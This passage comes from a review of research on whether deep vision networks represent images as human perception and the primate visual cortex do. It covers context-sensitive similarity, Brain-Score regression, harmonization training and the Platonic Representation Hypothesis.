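One argument for fitting is that people don't have one fixed arrangement of objects either. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that judgements of similarity depend on context, and Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can predict people's judgements very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. Peterson and colleagues interpret their weights in this way. A person comparing fruits attends to features that distinguish fruits, while the networks had learned features for separating 1,000 very different classes.

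In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of context on judgements that people had made about which of three images was the odd one out, with a fourth image in view. One set of three showed a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. When the fourth image was a deer, people picked the canoe, presumably because the deer drew attention to animals. A model that ignored the fourth image picked the dog, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles.

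Their context-sensitive model calculates the similarity of images i and j as

s = xᵢᵀ A xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the images' activity patterns after a general linear adjustment. The matrix A determines how much each feature counts, and a small added network computes it from the context image. This improved accuracy by up to 15% over a fitted model without context. It helped networks with and without AligNet training, and the benefit seemed to be largest for supervised classifiers.

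The result suggests that some of the mismatch in earlier experiments came from comparing a fixed representation with human judgements that change with context. It doesn't show that the networks adjust to context as people do, because the researchers had to add that ability and train it on human choices. Born and colleagues also note that their model can reweight any direction in the representation, whereas people seem able to shift attention only between certain dimensions. This flexibility probably makes it even harder to tell which network was most human-like before it was added.

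### Perceptual effects as distances

An experiment can test for a particular pattern in the distances without any fitting. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, collected known effects from research on perception, restated each as a comparison between distances, and tested for it in the layers of VGG-16. They found similar results in several other networks trained to classify objects.

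In the Thatcher effect, someone turns the eyes and mouth in a photograph of a face upside down. The face looks grotesque when it is upright but fairly normal when the whole picture is inverted. The normal and altered faces should therefore be farther apart when upright than when inverted, which makes the index

(d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

positive. For raw pixels the index is 0, because turning both pictures over doesn't change the distance between them.

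Jacob and colleagues found a strong effect in a VGG network trained to recognise faces and none in an untrained network. In the network trained on ImageNet, their index of the effect was positive in some middle layers but slightly negative in the last two. They count this effect among those that appear after training on objects, but the ImageNet network doesn't show it by their own criterion, which is based on the last layer.

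Other effects did appear with ImageNet training. People and monkeys find left-right mirror images more alike than images flipped top to bottom. The trained network's representations showed the same pattern, more strongly in later layers. The network was also worse at recognising objects in unusual settings, as people are, but its top-1 accuracy fell by 27 percentage points, compared with 13 or 14 for people in two earlier studies.

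The trained network lacked several effects seen in human vision. It didn't process three-dimensional shape or partly hidden objects as people do, divide objects into their natural parts, or separate a pattern from the surface that carries it. It also lacked the global advantage effect, in which people notice a figure's overall shape more readily than its details. An untrained network with random weights did show that effect, so training on ImageNet had removed a similarity to human vision. This fits the evidence from shuffled photographs that ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on local detail.

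## Whether more accurate networks better match the visual cortex and the image regions people use

People's similarity judgements reflect what they know about objects as well as how they see them, so recordings from the visual cortex are a more direct test of whether networks represent images as brains do. Most of these recordings come from macaque monkeys, because recording from single sites requires implanted electrodes. In 2014, the networks that classified objects best also predicted the recordings best. Networks have since become far more accurate, but their predictions of the recordings have stopped improving, and some researchers report that the predictions are getting worse. Researchers also disagree about whether accurate networks rely on the parts of an image that people find important.

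### Predicting a neuron from a network's units

Nobody knows which unit in a network, if any, corresponds to which neuron. Researchers therefore test whether a weighted sum of many units can predict a neuron's responses. The public ranking Brain-Score works roughly like this:

1. Researchers show monkeys a set of images, record the response at each electrode and average it over repeated showings.
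2. They run the same images through the network and note the activity of every unit in a layer.
3. For each electrode, they use most of the images to fit r̂ᵢ = b + Σₖ wₖfᵢₖ. Here fᵢₖ is the activity of unit k for image i, r̂ᵢ is the predicted response, and b and the weights wₖ are the numbers to be fitted.
4. They predict the responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
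5. They divide the result by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows, and use the layer that scores best.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) describe a test for IT cortex that uses 2,560 images and 168 electrodes. They fit the weights on 90% of the images, test them on the other 10%, and repeat this ten times.

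The correction for noise is needed because a neuron never responds exactly the same way twice. If even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only 0.8 with the recordings, a network that reaches 0.6 scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A layer can also have more units than there are images, enough to fit almost any responses by chance, so researchers usually combine the units into fewer components before fitting.

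As with networks fitted to similarity judgements, a high score means the layer contains the right information, but not that it arranges images as the cortex does.

The layer that best predicts an area also depends on where the area lies in the visual system. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* describes a CNN whose earlier layers best predicted V4, an intermediate area, and whose later layers best predicted IT. This supports the old comparison between the order of a network's layers and the path of signals through the brain.

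### Better classifiers, better predictions

Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques. The monkeys saw 1,960 images for a tenth of a second each. The images showed computer models of animals, cars, chairs and other objects in random positions, sizes and poses. The backgrounds were also random, so a network couldn't identify an object from its usual surroundings.

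Hand-designed models of the early visual areas could hardly classify these images. Three CNNs did much better: AlexNet, Zeiler and Fergus's network, and HMO, which Yamins and colleagues had developed. To compare the networks fairly with the brain, Cadieu and colleagues used only 80 units from each and added noise like that in the recordings. Under these conditions, Zeiler and Fergus's network supported classification as well as 80 sites in IT did.

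AlexNet and Zeiler and Fergus's network both classified the objects and predicted the IT recordings better than HMO, which had predicted IT well in earlier work. Linsley and colleagues attribute the influence of that earlier work to its finding that a network Yamins and colleagues had trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. This suggested that the visual cortex had evolved to recognise objects, and that building better classifiers would also produce better models of the brain.

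None of the three networks fully predicted the IT recordings, even after accounting for noise. They predicted IT about as well as recordings from V4 did, but the networks and V4 were accurate at partly different IT sites. Across sites, the accuracy of predictions from Zeiler and Fergus's network had a correlation of only 0.48 with the accuracy of those from V4, compared with 0.96 for those from AlexNet. The networks therefore seem to have captured somewhat different aspects of IT than V4 does.

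Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 model representations with activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They calculated how different the activity patterns were for every pair of 96 images, in the brain and in each model, and correlated the two sets of differences instead of fitting each neuron. The better classifiers were generally more like IT, both in electrode recordings from monkeys and in brain scans from people.

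The inferior temporal cortex (IT) separates animate from inanimate things and groups human faces with animal faces. Models trained without labels, or with only a few hundred labelled images, did not reproduce these divisions. AlexNet came closest, but none of its layers reached the noise ceiling for the human data. The network reached it only after the researchers added features that emphasised the divisions between animate and inanimate things, between faces and other objects, and between bodies and other objects. Cadieu and colleagues also found that the similarity structures of AlexNet and Zeiler and Fergus's network differed from IT's by more than noise could explain, until the researchers fitted the networks to the recordings.

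These results were good evidence that learning to classify photographs makes a network more like IT than earlier models were. But the models tested ranged from ones that could barely do the task to the first CNNs that did it well, so the results could not show what would happen as networks approached human accuracy.

### The reported reversal

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) covers 104 networks with Brain-Score results on three sets of recordings from inferotemporal (IT) cortex. In all three, the best scores fell as ImageNet accuracy increased.

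They then tested 135 networks on a different kind of recording, which mapped how strongly neurons responded to each part of a photograph. The maps came from two monkeys that looked at different points in the photograph, 256 for one and 49 for the other. The more accurate networks again predicted the neurons' responses less well. Training without labels, adversarial training, larger datasets and transformer designs didn't prevent this. In one very accurate network, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background, while the neurons responded mostly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces.

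This second test is small: each monkey saw only 14 photographs, and the electrodes were in areas that respond especially to faces, which are not an ImageNet class. The recordings in Brain-Score cover many more images and are not limited to face areas, so the agreement between the two tests matters more than either result alone.

Linsley and colleagues (2025) report that Brain-Score results rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70% and then declined. Networks at that turning point explained about half the variation in the IT recordings. A comparison of hundreds of networks from a public library also showed a rise and then a fall. EVA-02, from 2023, is more accurate than people on ImageNet but matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

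That example shows a lack of progress, not a decline. So does one from 2023, in which a network with 84.9% accuracy predicted the neurons as well as one with 74.3%. The evidence for a decline comes mainly from trend lines, and in the Brain-Score analysis these follow only the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy. Such a line can fall just because fewer networks are available at some levels. If scores vary randomly around the same average, the best of 100 networks will typically be 2.5 standard deviations above it, but the best of 10 only 1.5. This may not explain the whole decline, but a line through all the networks would be more convincing.

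Linsley and colleagues also examined which properties of a network predicted its fit to IT. Among the less accurate networks, higher ImageNet accuracy and more training data were associated with a better fit. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design choices they examined made a detectable difference, including the number of layers, the type of network and the diversity of the training data. We would expect this if the fit had levelled off.

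### Six hundred networks trained from scratch

Networks in a public library differ in design, data and training at once, so it is hard to tell what causes differences in their scores. Gokce and Schrimpf avoided this problem by training over 600 networks under controlled conditions. They varied the networks' design, size and number of training images, from one per class up to the full ImageNet and EcoSet datasets. They tested the networks on recordings from four visual areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT) and on how well they reproduced the way primates confuse objects with one another.

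They summarised the results with two curves, where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

The neural score levels off at 0.48. The behavioural score would eventually reach 1, a perfect match, but halving the remaining distance to 1 takes about 100,000 times as much computation (2^(1/0.06) is roughly 104,000). The networks in the study are far from a perfect match, so predicting one means extrapolating well beyond the data.

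Adding training images improved the match to the brain more than enlarging the network did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best way to use ten times the computation to improve this match is to train on about five times as many images and double the size of the network. Networks trained on photographs of places matched the brain less well than Gokce and Schrimpf's curves for ImageNet and EcoSet predicted, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped. Increasing scale improved the match to IT more than the match to V1 and V2.

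Networks that used only convolutions already had fairly high neural scores before training, when they could not yet recognise anything. Transformers started much lower and needed far more training images, but with enough data all the designs levelled off at similar scores. Scores also levelled off when networks were trained without labels.

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (Storrs et al., 2021) had reached a similar conclusion about design. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (Conwell et al., 2024) also studied human brain activity. It found no significant benefit from replacing ImageNet with a much larger version, according to a summary in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026). Networks trained on ImageNet's objects did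 match the brain much better than networks trained only on places or faces.

The levelling-off therefore appears in several kinds of study. But Gokce and Schrimpf's formula can't describe a rise followed by a fall, so the flat end of their curve doesn't rule out a decline. They also trained most of their networks on ImageNet or EcoSet, while Linsley and colleagues included networks trained on far larger datasets.

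### Comparing decisions instead of whole representations

Regression gives a network credit for predicting anything a neuron does, including responses that may have nothing to do with recognising objects. Qian and colleagues wanted to compare only the information that matters for classification. Their measure, decision variable correlation, works on two categories at a time:

1. They take the activity patterns that images of, say, boats and cars produce in a network or in a monkey's visual cortex, and reduce each to the same number of components.
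2. In each set of patterns, they find the direction that best separates boats from cars.
3. They give every image a score for its position along that direction, from clearly a boat to clearly a car. This score is the decision variable.
4. They correlate the network's scores with the monkey's, separately for the boats and for the cars, and average the results over all pairs of categories.

Correlating within each category is important because any two observers that can tell boats from cars will score the two categories differently, so mixing the categories would make all such observers look similar. Within the boats, the correlation shows whether both observers find the same boats the most car-like, even if neither makes a mistake.

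Noise lowers these correlations, so Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons or units into halves and calculated

corrected correlation = r_cross / r_self.

Here r_cross is the geometric mean of the correlations between a half from one observer and a half from the other, and r_self is the geometric mean of the correlations between each observer's own two halves. If the halves correlate at 0.2 between observers, 0.8 within the network and 0.5 within the monkey, then r_self = √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63 and the corrected value is 0.2 / 0.63 = 0.32.

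The recordings came from V4 and IT in two macaques, which had seen 3,200 images from eight categories. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57, while the correlation between monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet averaged 0.29. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70 between the two measures.

Thirteen networks trained on larger or multimodal datasets, including CLIP and Noisy Student, averaged 0.24. Nine adversarially trained networks averaged 0.27, although they agreed strongly with one another (0.69). Gokce and Schrimpf, however, found that brief adversarial training improved the match to the brain. The two studies used different networks and measures, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

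Qian and colleagues also re-examined the finding that networks share errors with one another far more often than people do. In those experiments, a network chose among 16 categories by pooling its probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On edge drawings, this made the networks strongly favour a few categories, and observers that favour the same categories tend to fail on the same images. When the team instead trained a simple classifier on each network's activity, most of the unusually high agreement between networks disappeared. On the monkey images, error consistency averaged 0.23 between networks, about the same as the 0.22 between the two monkeys, but only 0.13 between networks and monkeys.

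### A fall, a plateau or an effect of the metric

The main results on accuracy and the visual cortex are as follows:

| | Networks | Measure | Layer | Result for the most accurate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | Public submissions and a public library | Regression | Best-fitting | Fall |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Over 600 trained for the study | Regression | Best-fitting | Plateau |
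| Qian and colleagues | 43 trained on ImageNet | Decision variable correlation | Last before the output | Fall |

The plateau is well supported. None of these studies found that models of IT keep improving with accuracy among the most accurate networks, and Gokce and Schrimpf found the plateau in networks they had trained under controlled conditions.

Whether there is also a fall seems to depend on the measure and the choice of networks. All three studies used the same recordings for at least some of their results, so different monkeys or images can't explain the whole disagreement. Qian and colleagues found the clearest decline, but they examined only the last layer before the output. Training pushes that layer to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, which may make it less like a monkey's brain in how it tells boats from cars. An earlier layer might match the brain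 better, and applying decision variable correlation to every layer would help settle this.

The shared recordings are also a weakness, because they come from two monkeys viewing images of computer-generated objects on unrelated backgrounds. Linsley and colleagues' photographs were closer to ImageNet but numbered only 28. Recordings from more animals looking at many ordinary photographs would make it easier to tell whether the newest networks match the visual cortex worse than older ones or only no better.

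### The image regions people find important

A network can also differ from people in which parts of a photograph it relies on. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) measured this with data from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. In both, a player marks the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The partner is another person in Clicktionary and a network in ClickMe. The share of players who marked each pixel gives a map of the important regions. ClickMe has maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs and Clicktionary for 200.

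Fel and colleagues calculated each network's attribution map from the gradient ∂f/∂x, which measures how much the network's score f would change if a pixel x changed slightly. They ranked the pixels in the human map and in the network's map by importance and correlated the two rankings. They then divided this correlation by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players.

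People mostly marked the faces of animals and the working parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel. Networks relied more on the surroundings. Among 84 networks, DenseNet121 agreed with people most, at 38% of the human level (an uncorrected correlation of about 0.25). More accurate networks agreed less with people. ConvNeXt had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 85.8%, but its agreement was only 22% of the human level, the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy.

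Even these scores overstate how closely the networks match people. Photographers tend to put objects in the middle, so the average of all the ClickMe maps is a blob near the centre. Using this blob for every photograph predicted people's choices better than half of the 84 networks did.

In the 2025 comparison, Linsley and colleagues again found that agreement with the human maps rose with accuracy and then fell. This time it peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half the variation in those maps. A different network may have come first partly because they smoothed the gradients before comparing them, though they also tested many more networks.

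Attribution maps don't measure the same thing as the games. Gradients show how sensitive a network's score is to tiny changes in each pixel, not which regions the network needs. If the score were a simple weighted sum of pixels, for example, each pixel's gradient would be its weight, so the map would be identical for every photograph, wherever the object was. People playing the games mark what they think will help a partner, which may differ from what their own vision uses. Eye tracking doesn't require people to choose regions, but it has limits too. *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues, 2021) compared the gaze of 45 people with maps from three networks and found that eye tracking and attribution maps produce results at fundamentally different resolutions.

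Fel and colleagues therefore ran another test that didn't involve gradients. They gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a photograph contained an animal. Each photograph showed only part of the object, from 1% to 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked as important. The researchers compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy improved as more of the object appeared. More accurate networks were again less like people, so imperfect attribution maps can't be the only reason for the trend. But the most human-like network was the BagNet with 33-pixel windows, which can't use an object's overall shape, so a network can do well on this test while recognising objects very differently from people.

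### Training networks towards human maps

If accurate networks look at the wrong regions because of how they were trained, different training should correct this. Fel and colleagues developed a method called harmonization, which adds the ClickMe maps to ordinary training. It minimises

E + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²,

where E is the usual classification error, g is the network's attribution map and h is the human map for the same photograph. Pᵢ produces a series of smaller and blurrier copies of each map, so the two have to agree on the general region as well as the details. The function z puts both maps on the same scale, and the plus sign keeps only the areas of above-average importance. The last term keeps the network's weights wⱼ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. For photographs without a human map, the method leaves out the middle term.

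Harmonization increased a vision transformer's agreement with the ClickMe maps from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its top-1 accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and a ResNet-50 improved similarly. EfficientNet's agreement also rose a great deal, but its accuracy hardly changed. The method trains networks to agree with the ClickMe maps, so the other tests are more informative. The harmonized networks also agreed better with the Clicktionary maps, which cover different photographs, and responded to partly visible objects more as people do, although the training included neither.

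In 2023, Linsley and colleagues harmonized six networks and tested them on the neurons whose responses the team had mapped across photographs. The harmonized networks predicted these neurons' responses significantly better than the best ordinary network in both monkeys. Since the training used no brain recordings, this suggests that the image regions people consider important are also important to IT. The networks still explained only 50% to 60% of the variation in the neurons' responses.

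However, the improvement may be partly specific to those neurons. ClickMe players tend to mark the faces of animals, and the electrodes were in areas that respond to faces, so any training that made networks rely more on faces might have helped. The harmonized networks would need to match neurons from other parts of IT equally well before we could conclude that harmonization makes networks more brain-like in general.

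Together, the harmonization and AligNet results show that networks can be both highly accurate and human-like, at least on these measures, if researchers train them with human data. This makes it less likely that networks must lose human-like features to become accurate, and more likely that ordinary training doesn't favour those features.

### What a prediction score can establish

Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object to judging networks by how well they predict brain activity. They argue that because many features occur together in images, a network can predict neurons' responses to a fixed set of images well while using quite different features from the brain. They recommend controlled experiments that change one feature at a time to show which features are responsible, and argue that networks fail to explain most of what psychologists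 have learned from such experiments.

Suppose a neuron responds to the shape of an animal and a network's unit responds to fur. If half the images show an animal, half show fur, and 95% show either both or neither, the correlation between shape and fur is 0.90, so the unit will predict the neuron very well. As with the cows and camels, new images from the same collection won't reveal the difference. That requires images with one feature but not the other, such as a shaved dog or a fur coat.

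Comparing similarity structures doesn't solve the problem, because two representations can place the same images close together for different reasons. Qian and colleagues note that the method doesn't identify the features involved. Networks with good neural scores can also differ greatly from people. Some of the networks whose late-layer metamers people couldn't recognise were among the best at predicting the visual cortex.

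The objection is weaker against comparisons in which researchers change one thing about a network and measure the effect on its score. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on object photographs improves the match to IT much more than training on digits does. This is evidence about which kind of training produces IT-like features, even if it doesn't identify the features. Cadieu and colleagues used random backgrounds, which ruled out correlations between objects and their surroundings as an explanation, but not correlations between shape and texture. They also wrote that whether networks compute in the same way as the primate visual system was still unknown.

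Golan and colleagues replied to Bowers and colleagues in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* (2023). They think a failed experiment counts against a particular network, not against networks in general. This is a good defence of using networks in research, but it also implies that a high prediction score doesn't make any given network a correct account of vision.

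Linsley and colleagues cite harmonization as evidence that networks can be a suitable way to model vision. They changed which image regions the networks relied on, and the networks became better at predicting neurons' responses. This is stronger evidence than a ranking of existing networks, because it links the improvement to a known change in training. But it doesn't show that a network and a neuron respond to the same property within those regions. For example, a harmonized network could rely on a dog's face, as people do, and still recognise it by the texture of the fur.

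## Whether networks converge on one representation as they grow

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks converge on a single representation as they grow and learn from more varied data, because they are all modelling the same world. If human vision has also come close to that representation, capable networks should become human-like without anyone intending it, which would strengthen the argument from accuracy.

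### Three reasons to expect convergence

The first reason is that every additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to separate cows from camels can rely on the colour of the ground. If it must also judge distances and name plants, far fewer representations will work.

The second reason is that large networks are more likely to reach the best representation, whereas two small ones may both be unable to compute it and fall short in different ways.

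Large networks can also fit the same data in more complicated ways, which might make their representations less alike. Huh and colleagues still expect convergence, and their third reason is that training favours simple solutions, a preference they expect to strengthen with size.

They also describe an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to tell whether the two occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches

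log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is how often the two occur together. Suppose cows and grass each make up 10% of observations. If they were unrelated, 1% of pairs would be a cow and then grass. If the actual share is 5%, the ratio is 5 and the similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. A second network that learns from captions instead of photographs ends up with the same similarities, provided that captions and photographs both preserve all the information about the scene. Real captions don't, and Huh and colleagues accept that systems with access to different information can't fully converge.

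One test of this idea measured which colours tend to occur within a few pixels of each other in small photographs and arranged the colours accordingly. The arrangement resembled a standard map of the differences people see between colours. Human-like structure can therefore arise from image statistics alone, at least for colour, which is much simpler than objects. Arranging objects by the same rule would place cows close to grass, the kind of link that a classifier can misuse as a shortcut.

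The convergence hypothesis gives only limited support to the claim that ImageNet classifiers have learned human-like representations. Huh and colleagues restrict it to systems that do well at many tasks, and sorting images into 1,000 classes is one task. They say that a system built for one purpose may do better with shortcuts. Consistent with this restriction, they found that CLIP's representation agreed less with those of language models after further training on ImageNet classification.

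### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues check whether they place the same images close together. For each image i, they list its k nearest neighbours in each network, Aᵢ and Bᵢ, and calculate

alignment = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k,

where n is the number of images. Suppose k is 2 and the images show a dog, a wolf, a cat, a tractor and a truck. One network's nearest neighbours for the dog are the wolf and the cat, and another's are the wolf and the tractor, perhaps because both stand on grass. They share one neighbour of two, so the dog contributes 0.5. Unrelated networks would also score 0.5 here on average, because chance alignment is k / (n − 1), or 2/4. With 1,000 images and k = 10, chance is only 0.01.

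Huh and colleagues compared the representations of 78 vision networks and measured how many of 19 other classification tasks each network could solve. Networks that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while the weak ones differed from the rest and from one another. But 60 of the 78 were ResNets trained without labels, many of them on synthetic images, so the strong and weak networks differed in training data as well as in ability.

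Huh and colleagues also compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the highest alignment was 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared on average only 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. That is about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

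### Re-tests that correct for size and chance

Larger networks can seem more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned, according to Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Measures that compare all the distances or correlations in two representations give unrelated networks a higher score when their layers have more units. Researchers also usually take the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score.

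Their correction shuffles the images for one network, so that its representation of a dog might be compared with the other network's representation of a truck. It then repeats the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times gives the range of scores that arise by chance. If the observed score is s and 95% of chance scores fall below τ, the corrected score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with τ = 0.35 becomes about 0.08.

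Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when they used a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 when they used shared neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which images are close together but not on how far apart they are. Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on shared neighbours, so their central result holds, but it supports a weaker claim than convergence on one common representation.

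You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute that the agreement is only local. For each network, they link all the images into one tree with the shortest possible total length, then count the links that two networks share. This agreement also rose with ability after the correction. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, agreement fell and the trend flattened. However, such a tree always links each image to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of all links. Some of the agreement they call global may therefore be agreement about close neighbours.

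The distinction between neighbours and distances matters for the comparison with people, because networks and people differ most on broad categories. Two networks can both place a lizard closest to another lizard while placing lizards as a group near lettuces. Both re-tests compare vision with language, so they don't show whether the similarity between vision networks is also limited to neighbours.

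*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compares vision networks directly and finds less support for the hypothesis. For each of 162 networks, the study reduced the similarities among 22,248 photographs to 50 dimensions, such as being food or being round. It then matched each network's dimensions with every other network's and measured how closely they corresponded. On a scale where 0 is chance, the most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, while repeated runs of the method on a single network typically agreed at 0.84. A network's overlap with the others was unrelated to its ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of −0.04) or its size (0.08).

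This seems to contradict the finding that stronger networks are more alike, but both results would make sense if networks need reasonably broad training to become alike and further gains in accuracy then add little similarity. In this study too, networks trained for narrow purposes, such as removing noise from images, shared little with the rest.

### Dimensions that networks share with the brain

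Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked whether what networks share with each other is also what they share with people. They divided each layer's activity into independent dimensions, more than 200,000 in total, and scored each dimension on how well it could be predicted from other networks' activity and how well it could be predicted from the brain activity of eight people, scanned while they viewed the same 872 photographs.

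Most dimensions were peculiar to one network and had no counterpart in the brain scans, so they scored close to zero on both measures. A small number scored high on both. The correlation between the two scores was 0.61 for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 0.65 for networks of different designs and 0.68 for networks trained on different tasks. Part of this correlation arises because a network's activity also tends to vary most along shared dimensions. After Chen and Bonner corrected for that, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

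In the last layer before the output, the most widely shared dimensions grouped photographs by content, such as animals, food and sports. Similarly, in the comparison of 162 networks, people found 78% of the least shared dimensions impossible to interpret, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. Networks with more shared dimensions also tended to predict monkeys' IT recordings better (a correlation of 0.74) and agree more with people's odd-one-out choices (0.76). In eight of nine cases, networks shared more with others after researchers had trained them further on human similarity judgements.

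This is the best evidence that convergence and human-likeness go together, but it doesn't show that more accurate networks are more human-like. Networks that share more with other networks are more human-like, but among the same 162 networks, the more accurate ones did not share more.

Networks may also share less with the brain than they appear to. When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most shared dimensions of each network, its similarity structure matched the brain's as well as before, or slightly better. Those few dimensions may be the core of vision, or the usual comparison of similarity structures may be insensitive to the other dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* favours the second explanation, because it found that people's visual activity is spread over a very large number of dimensions that different people share. A network that matches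 ten of them could still lack most of the rest.

### Why networks could agree with one another and not with people

Chen and Bonner point out that networks can share features that have little to do with human vision. For example, networks trained to count the red pixels in an image would all represent that count. The two researchers also found that untrained networks had many dimensions in common, simply because they received the same photographs, but these shared dimensions matched the brain much less well than those of trained networks.

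Trained networks also share features that people lack. ImageNet networks misclassify many of the same altered images, and an adversarial pattern that people hardly notice often fools several networks at once. These widely shared features are useful for the task, so pressure to perform well can lead networks to similar representations that are not human-like.

Networks could also converge, and become more like people, because researchers keep choosing similar ones. Huh and colleagues point out that researchers often set out to imitate human abilities and favour designs that run well on existing hardware. This selection could affect the comparison of 162 networks too, since all of them were built for tasks that people care about.

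*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. Suppose a unit is active whenever a photograph shows a cow or a certain kind of pasture. It might represent cows and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "cow or pasture". Finding the same pattern of activity in another network, or in a brain, wouldn't show which is right. Researchers would have to find out how the system uses the activity.

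### One picture, two kinds of network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that can perform well while working in very different ways inside. The case for convergence assumes that good performance leaves little room for such differences. Each network in the paper draws a single picture rather than classifying images. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre as input and outputs the pixel's colour.

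Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose the most interesting of 15 pictures as parents, and the site made a new generation by randomly changing the networks that drew them. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took the network that drew it, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it in the ordinary way until it drew the same skull.

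Because the networks take only positions as input, the researchers could display what each unit does as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and the two halves of the picture become symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning.

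Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one thing, such as the shape of an eye, in two unconnected ways, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem. Part of their evidence is that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese.

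Individual units can look disorderly just because a network spreads its features across them. Kumar and colleagues therefore also looked at combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The difference between the two networks remained.

The result counts against Huh and colleagues' third reason. A symmetrical picture has a simple description (draw one half and mirror it), but ordinary training didn't find that description. The result has little bearing on the first two reasons, because the network was trained on only one task and the experiment didn't test whether a larger network would have done better.

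These networks also differ from image classifiers in ways that limit the comparison:

- A drawing network sees every possible input during training, so it never has to deal with anything new. A classifier has to handle photographs it has never seen, which makes some disorderly solutions fail.
- Picbreeder's visitors chose pictures by eye over many generations, and probably favoured networks whose random changes produced sensible variations. The tidy organisation may therefore come partly from human judgement, which ordinary training did not include.
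- The bred networks had grown a structure suited to their picture, including units that compute symmetrical functions. The trained network had to use that structure with random starting weights.

Kumar and colleagues call this a toy domain and use it as an analogy for large models. Two follow-ups, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) and *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), still draw on Picbreeder networks. The original experiment shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different representations. Finding out whether this happens in classifiers that perform equally well requires comparing classifiers directly, and such comparisons have found some shared dimensions and many unshared ones.

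### Training objective and size

The training objective might make networks human-like even if accuracy doesn't. Discriminative training teaches a network to predict an image's label. Generative training teaches it which images are likely to occur, so it has to represent some features that are irrelevant to the label. Some researchers have claimed that generative models are more human-like, but the models they compared usually also differed in design and data.

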